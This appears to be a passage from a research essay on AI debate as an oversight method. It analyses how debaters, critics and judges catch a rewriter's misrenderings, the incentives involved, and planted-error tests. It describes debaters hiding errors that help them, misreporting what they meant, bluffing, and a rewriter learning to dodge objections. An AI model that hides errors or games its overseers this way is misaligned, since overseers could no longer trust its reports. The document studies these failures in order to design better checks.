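The verifier's dilemma remains. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone can check Arbitrum's results, but using BoLD requires a checker to lock up at least 3,600 ETH, and the checker typically earns nothing while the results are correct. Large users may check anyway to protect their own money, much as a debater checks renderings to protect its case.

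Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes testing the checkers directly. The system occasionally picks a checker at random and asks for two values that the checker could know only by processing the latest transactions. In Lee's mathematical model, tests in fewer than 1% of periods and penalties below $1,000 are enough to keep checkers working. Anchuri and colleagues study payments to participants who prove that they did the computation, and find that one operator can often collect several payments under different names. On Arbitrum, with the default settings and a total reward that never falls as more names register, such payments would support at most two independent operators, though a more demanding proof could raise this to 29.

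### Planting errors to keep debaters alert

The dilemma would affect debaters if the rewriter became very reliable. Suppose the adjudicator sustains 80% of valid objections, g is 0.10 and the penalty is 0.05. Finding a harmful error then gains a debater 0.07 on average (0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.05). If the developer deducts 0.001 for the computation used to check a turn, checking has a net benefit only when more than about one turn in 70 contains such an error. If the rewriter made one harmful error in a thousand turns, training would teach debaters to skip the check.

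Planted misrenderings could be used to train a separate checker, and they could also give debaters a reason to keep checking the renderings. Planting would be much cheaper than it was for Truebit, because the bounty for catching an error is only a number added to the debater's reward. The developer can also restore the original wording before the judge reads the turn.

Planted errors might even persuade a debater to report a mistake that helps it. Suppose that a misrendering raises A's chance of winning by h if nobody objects, and that A believes a share π of the errors it sees are planted. Since the developer will repair those anyway, A gives up h only when the error is real. If the bounty for a planted error is B, and A's objections to real errors always succeed, reporting pays when

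πB > (1 − π)h.

If h is 0.10 and half the errors are planted, any bounty above 0.10 is enough. If only a tenth are planted, the bounty has to exceed 0.90, almost as much as winning the debate is worth. A developer would therefore have to plant errors about as often as the rewriter makes them. Doing so could correct some of the misrenderings that both debaters would otherwise leave alone because each expects to benefit from them.

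It works only if A can't tell planted errors from real ones. Truebit hides the incorrect answer behind a code, but a debater has to read the rendering. A model trained on thousands of planted errors may learn to recognise them. The safest source of planted errors would be real mistakes the rewriter made in earlier debates, confirmed by people. Lee's kind of test would be less useful here, because processing the transactions on a rollup is enough to reveal a false result, whereas a debater can read a rendering closely and still miss a change in meaning.

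### When there is no settled right answer

Baseball and Truebit can punish failed challenges heavily because they can establish who was right. Baseball had to define the strike zone precisely. The zone is as wide as home plate, its top is at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%, and the tracking system measures the ball above the middle of the plate. Truebit requires everyone to simulate the same simple machine, because even a slight difference between two versions of it could cost an honest participant its deposit.

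Some questions of fidelity are just as clear-cut. A program can check whether a number is missing, so a debater that falsely claims one is missing deserves the full penalty. But two careful adjudicators may disagree about whether "generally" means the same as "usually". An adjudicator that sustains 80% of valid objections to missing numbers might sustain only 60% of valid objections on questions like this, so a penalty that suits the clear cases may deter debaters from raising valid objections in the doubtful ones.

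When video evidence isn't clear and convincing either way, baseball officials let the original call stand, though this doesn't apply to balls and strikes. In 2026, teams used video review to challenge 1,294 other decisions, such as whether a runner was safe. KSL reports that officials overturned 52.9%, confirmed 18.8% and let the other 28.4% stand for this reason.

An adjudicator of renderings could likewise leave the text alone and impose no penalty when it can't decide. Suppose it sustains 60% of valid objections, firmly rejects 10% and can't decide on 30%, while for spurious ones the figures are 40%, 40% and 20%. With g at 0.10, any penalty between 0.10 and 0.60 would work, compared with 0.067 to 0.15 if every failure carried the penalty. Debaters would learn to aim spurious objections at ambiguous passages, where a failed objection might go unpenalized. A quota could limit this if undecided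 objections counted towards it.

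## Debates on code and logic: when an opponent is a reliable checker

Quotas and penalties influence when a debater objects, but they don't ensure that it notices the rewriter's errors or that the adjudicator recognises a valid objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has evidence on both points, because the researchers could compare critics' opinions of about 3,000 solutions with the right answers. The critics weren't trained to win and were free to agree with the work they assessed.

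### A critic that may agree

As in the mathematics experiments, the roles were a proposer, a critic and a weaker judge. The critic, a copy of the proposer, first declared whether it agreed with the solution. Both then made two rounds of simultaneous speeches before the judge ruled. In the programming debates, the critic was told in the prompt that it would lose if it disputed a solution the judge accepted, so it had a reason to agree with good work.

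The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solutions to the judge with no critic present.

The measure of success was macro-F1, which penalises a judge that favours one verdict. For wrong solutions, precision P is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall R is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for correct solutions. If three-quarters of the solutions were correct, a judge that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.86 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.43.

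| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | How often the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | ARC | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
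| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, mostly by making them accept fewer wrong solutions. The size of the benefit is less certain. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

### What made a critic useful

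The researchers found that pairings succeeded only when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but in the two unsuccessful pairings the judge alone could check about as well as the critic.

The judge also had to check the critic's claim for itself instead of summarising it as one more opinion. In one successful debate, the proposer's program had to build a tree, a branching structure of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. The program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three points and a total of 3, found that the total had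 to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In one of the gpt-oss debates, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge replied that the program handled 0 as a special case. The program had no such special case, but the judge rejected the objection with 99% confidence.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more. There were only five pairings, and the three successful ones involved the most capable models, so general ability might explain some of the difference. The figures for how often judges did their own checking come from one model's reading of the transcripts, which no person verified. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plainer account of the work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, recommends testing for both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate.

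The same test would suit an adjudicator of renderings. Comparing two short passages is fairly easy, so the debaters are less likely to know something the adjudicator doesn't. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the same model as the debaters, the benefit of debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge was much better on its own. If an adjudicator could find misrenderings as well as the debaters, it could check every turn itself, and a right to object would add little. The debaters' advantage is likely to be greatest where spotting an error depends on knowing the rest of the debate or what the author meant, such as when "the trial" is changed to "a trial".

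The rebuttals did not measurably improve the judge's verdicts. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Rebuttals changed 104 of the smallest judge's rejections to acceptances and 28 of its acceptances to rejections, but its verdicts were no better overall. This supports having a debater state its whole objection at once. However, a reply from the rewriter may become more valuable once debaters learn to bluff, as replies did with Google DeepMind's weakened judge.

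### How often critics missed or invented flaws

The critics rarely invented a flaw. They disputed a correct solution in 0.8% and 1.7% of the ARC debates, and in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates. They missed real flaws much more often. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Critic | Task | Debates with an invented flaw | Wrong solutions the critic disputed (recall) | Disputed solutions that were wrong (precision) |
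|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC | 0.8% | 78% | 97% |
| Opus 4.6 | ARC | 1.7% | 49% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 3.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 3.5% | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 10.7% | 63% | 67% |

When a critic missed a flaw, it had usually accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the solution only within it. A debater could make a similar mistake by reading the rendering first and asking whether it sounds right. It would do better to list the claims and qualifications in its original turn, then look for each one in the rendering.

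The invented flaws often came from careless checking. One critic skipped a step when tracing a program, then repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. Another misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and kept insisting on it after the proposer quoted the grid back. The researchers suggest that invented flaws are rarer on ARC because a false rule has to look plausible against several examples, while a false account of what a program does can convince anyone who doesn't run it. When debaters object to renderings, a program can catch misquotations, so the greater danger is a plausible but false account of what a sentence implies.

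Precision would probably be lower for renderings, because between 26% and 40% of the solutions were wrong and a good rewriter should make errors far less often. Qwen3.5-122B disputed 73% of wrong solutions and about 5% of correct ones. If a debater did equally well on 1,000 renderings, 20 of which contained an error, it would report about 15 of the errors and object to about 47 faithful renderings, so only a quarter of its objections would be valid.

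### Who would report each error

Unlike the critics in these experiments, a debater would sometimes gain by hiding a flaw. In the drug debate, A wrote that the trial found the drug cut deaths "by about a third in patients over 65". Whether a debater reports a misrendering of that sentence depends on which side they expect it to hurt.

| Effect of the misrendering | Example | Would A, the author, report it? | Would B, the opponent, report it? |
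|---|---|---|---|
| Hurts its author | "The drug may have reduced deaths in patients over 65", and the judge finds this unconvincing | Yes | No |
| Helps its author and hurts the opponent | The age limit disappears, and the judge believes the broader claim | No | Yes |
| Seems to hurt both | "May have reduced deaths" makes A's case look weak, but also spoils B's plan to attack a definite claim | Yes | Yes |
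| Escapes both debaters | "The trial" becomes "a trial", and neither sees that this matters | No | No |
| Seems to help both | The age limit disappears, A expects the judge to believe the claim, and B expects to refute it | No | No |

Since the debate is zero-sum, the third and fifth rows can arise only when the debaters disagree about how the judge will react.

If only authors could object, the errors in the second row would go unreported, and those may be the most common kind. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. If extra certainty helps the author, an author who reported every change that hurt their own case would still leave 60% to 67% of the shifts in certainty in place. An opponent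 who could also object could report most of them. If only opponents could object, A would have no remedy when the rewriter weakened A's argument.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. In the medical texts, a Claude 4.5 model had made 20% of sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Both debaters should therefore be able to check a corrected passage, even if only one objected to the first version.

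### Why an author might wait or misreport its meaning

A calculation shows how much an author could gain from the late objections discussed earlier. Suppose the rewriter drops "in patients over 65" from A's claim. This raises A's chance of winning by 10 points if B overlooks the error and lowers it by 20 points if B attacks the broader claim. If B is equally likely to do either, leaving the error lowers A's chance by 5 points on average, so A would object if it had to decide before B replied.

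Now suppose A can object after B's reply, and that a correction fully repairs the damage. A can then wait, keeping the 10 points if B overlooks the error and objecting only if B attacks it. Waiting is worth 5 points on average, so A hides an error it would otherwise have reported. A deadline before B's reply would prevent this, but letting B revise its reply would not, because A would still gain whenever B overlooked the error.

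Only the debater who wrote a turn knows what it meant, which gives it an advantage in checking the rewrite. If the debate concerns two trials, A knows which one it meant by "the trial" and can spot when the rewriter picks the wrong one, an error that B and the adjudicator would miss. But if the other trial turns out to have better evidence, A gains by claiming that it meant that one. A debater's knowledge is useful only if the debater has a reason to report it truthfully, and the mathematics critics lost that reason when they were trained to win.

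An adjudicator could give more weight to reports that seem to go against the reporter's interest. If A objects that the rendering overstates the strength of A's evidence, A is less likely to be bluffing. The objection doesn't prove A is honest, because A may expect B to attack the stronger claim.

### How well models detect unfaithful text

Research on summaries gives a better idea of how hard it is to find a misrendering. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tested MADISSE, a system in which four copies of a model debate whether a summary is faithful to its source. The system assigns two copies the starting position that the summary is faithful and the other two the position that it isn't. The copies debate for up to three rounds and can change position. If they still disagree, a panel of further copies decides by majority vote.

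The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries that the system accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. These are the results with Llama 3 70B, an open model that is now old:

| Source of the summaries | One model alone | Debate without assigned positions | Debate with assigned positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeetingBank (meetings) | 68.2% | 69.1% | 75.1% |
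| MediaSum (interviews) | 56.2% | 63.1% | 66.6% |
| CNN (news) | 60.2% | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| XSum (news) | 68.1% | 70.2% | 75.1% |

On three of the four sets, debate added little until some of the agents were assigned to argue that the summary was wrong. This fits the finding that the critic's first message mattered more than the rebuttals. Both results suggest that the benefit comes more from making someone look for a flaw than from further discussion. MADISSE found more errors than the simpler methods, but it also raised more false alarms. Its agents earned no reward for winning, so the false alarms came from the assigned position alone.

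Newer models do better. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported statements in two sets of news summaries. The models agreed with the existing human labels 86% to 89% of the time. On the larger set, this is a modest improvement over calling every summary faithful, which would have scored 82%.

Some of the models' apparent mistakes were probably mistakes in the labels. Two researchers re-examined cases where the models and labels disagreed. When both models contradicted the label, the researchers sided with the models 71% of the time in one set and 87% in the other. They could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, but the result is still a reason not to treat old labels as the truth.

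Some disputes over faithfulness have no clear answer. Professional linguists working with Koupaee and colleagues judged 131 of 770 summary sentences (17%) ambiguous enough that reasonable readers could disagree about whether they were faithful. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that about 9% of sentences in model-written summaries could be confirmed only with outside knowledge. One summary credited the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six Masters titles, while the source mentioned only the green jackets that winners receive. A debate rewriter might likewise replace "the trial published last May" with the trial's name. Even if the name is correct, B might have planned to point out that A hadn't identified its source.

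People also disagree about changes in certainty. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two versions of a sentence sounded more certain, agreement among the participants was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

These detectors also test only half of fidelity. They check whether the source supports everything in the summary, so a summary that leaves out the main argument can pass. That is reasonable for summaries, which have to omit things, but a rendering shouldn't. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found that such one-way scores favor models that say less, and that counting omissions changes which models look best. Checking only for omissions wouldn't be enough either. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, found that unsupported claims were the most common failure in 1,800 model-written summaries of clinical trials. A debater or adjudicator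 should check both that the original supports every claim in the rendering and that the rendering keeps every relevant claim in the original.

### A test with planted misrenderings

None of these experiments measured whether debaters report a rewriter's errors. Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in some renderings, leaving the others faithful, and counting what the debaters report. The planted errors, described earlier as an incentive to keep checking, would here let researchers score those reports.

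1. People check renderings of a large number of debate turns and correct them until they agree that each is faithful.
2. The researchers plant one error in each of a random sample of the renderings. Some errors add a claim, some drop one, and others make a claim stronger or weaker.
3. Fresh copies of the judge read the debates with and without each error, to measure which side it helps. Each debater also predicts the effect privately, which identifies errors that both would prefer to leave.
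4. The author and the opponent inspect each rendering separately and report any errors. A report is valid only if it identifies the planted error.
5. The researchers train the debaters to win debates and repeat the test on new turns.

The test needs to measure both recall, the share of planted errors that the debaters report, and precision, the share of their reports that are valid. Suppose 1,000 renderings contain 200 planted errors. Before training, the debaters make 150 reports, of which 120 are valid, so recall is 60% and precision is 80%. After training, they make 500 reports, of which 150 are valid, so recall rises to 75% but precision falls to 30%. A developer who measured only recall would think the debaters had become better checkers.

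The researchers should report recall separately for each row of the earlier table, and for the author alone, the opponent alone and the two together. If an author reported 90% of the errors that hurt it and none of those that help it, an average would hide this. Testing about 80 errors of each kind before training and another 80 after would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 60%. The researchers should also publish the share of faithful renderings that draw an objection, so that a developer whose rewriter makes fewer errors than were included in the test can estimate how precise the objections would be.

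If recall falls after training, the debaters may have stopped noticing errors or may have chosen to hide them. To find out which, the researchers could show the same renderings to copies of the trained debaters and tell them that no debate depends on the answer. If the copies report errors that the debaters left alone, the debaters probably can spot the errors but lack an incentive to report them, so better rewards or a deadline might help. If the copies miss the errors too, the developer needs a better checker.

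The planted errors should be ones that several people agree are errors, with ambiguous cases in a separate group. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports this lesson from earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a popular programming benchmark. In those debates, judges accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the benchmark's tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The paper attributes this result to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, which had marked some reasonable solutions as wrong.

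As in training, the planted errors should be supplemented with the rewriter's real mistakes. People would have to find those mistakes first, so recall on them would still exclude errors nobody has noticed.

### What silence from both debaters is worth

When neither debater objects to a rendering, how far the developer can assume it is faithful depends on recall, the share of errors that the debaters report. Suppose 5% of renderings contain an error and the debaters object to 5% of the faithful ones. If they report 80% of the errors between them, only 1.1% of the renderings that draw no objection contain one. If they report 30%, the figure is 3.7%, so the developer learns very little from the lack of an objection.

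A good average can still hide a particular kind of error. If both debaters prefer to leave a certain type of error uncorrected, they will stay silent whether or not it is present, so their silence is no evidence about it. Quotas and penalties make this worse by discouraging objections to small errors.

Two debaters may also be little better than one at noticing errors. If each notices 60% of errors independently, together they miss 16%. If they are copies of one model and overlook exactly the same errors, they miss 40%. A rewriter built from that model might overlook those errors too. Using different models for the debaters and the rewriter would probably help, though models trained on similar data could still overlook similar errors.

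Silence from the debaters would become even weaker evidence if a developer trained the rewriter to attract fewer objections. Objections could fall because the rewriter became more faithful or because it learned which errors both debaters prefer to leave uncorrected, and the drop alone would not show which had happened.
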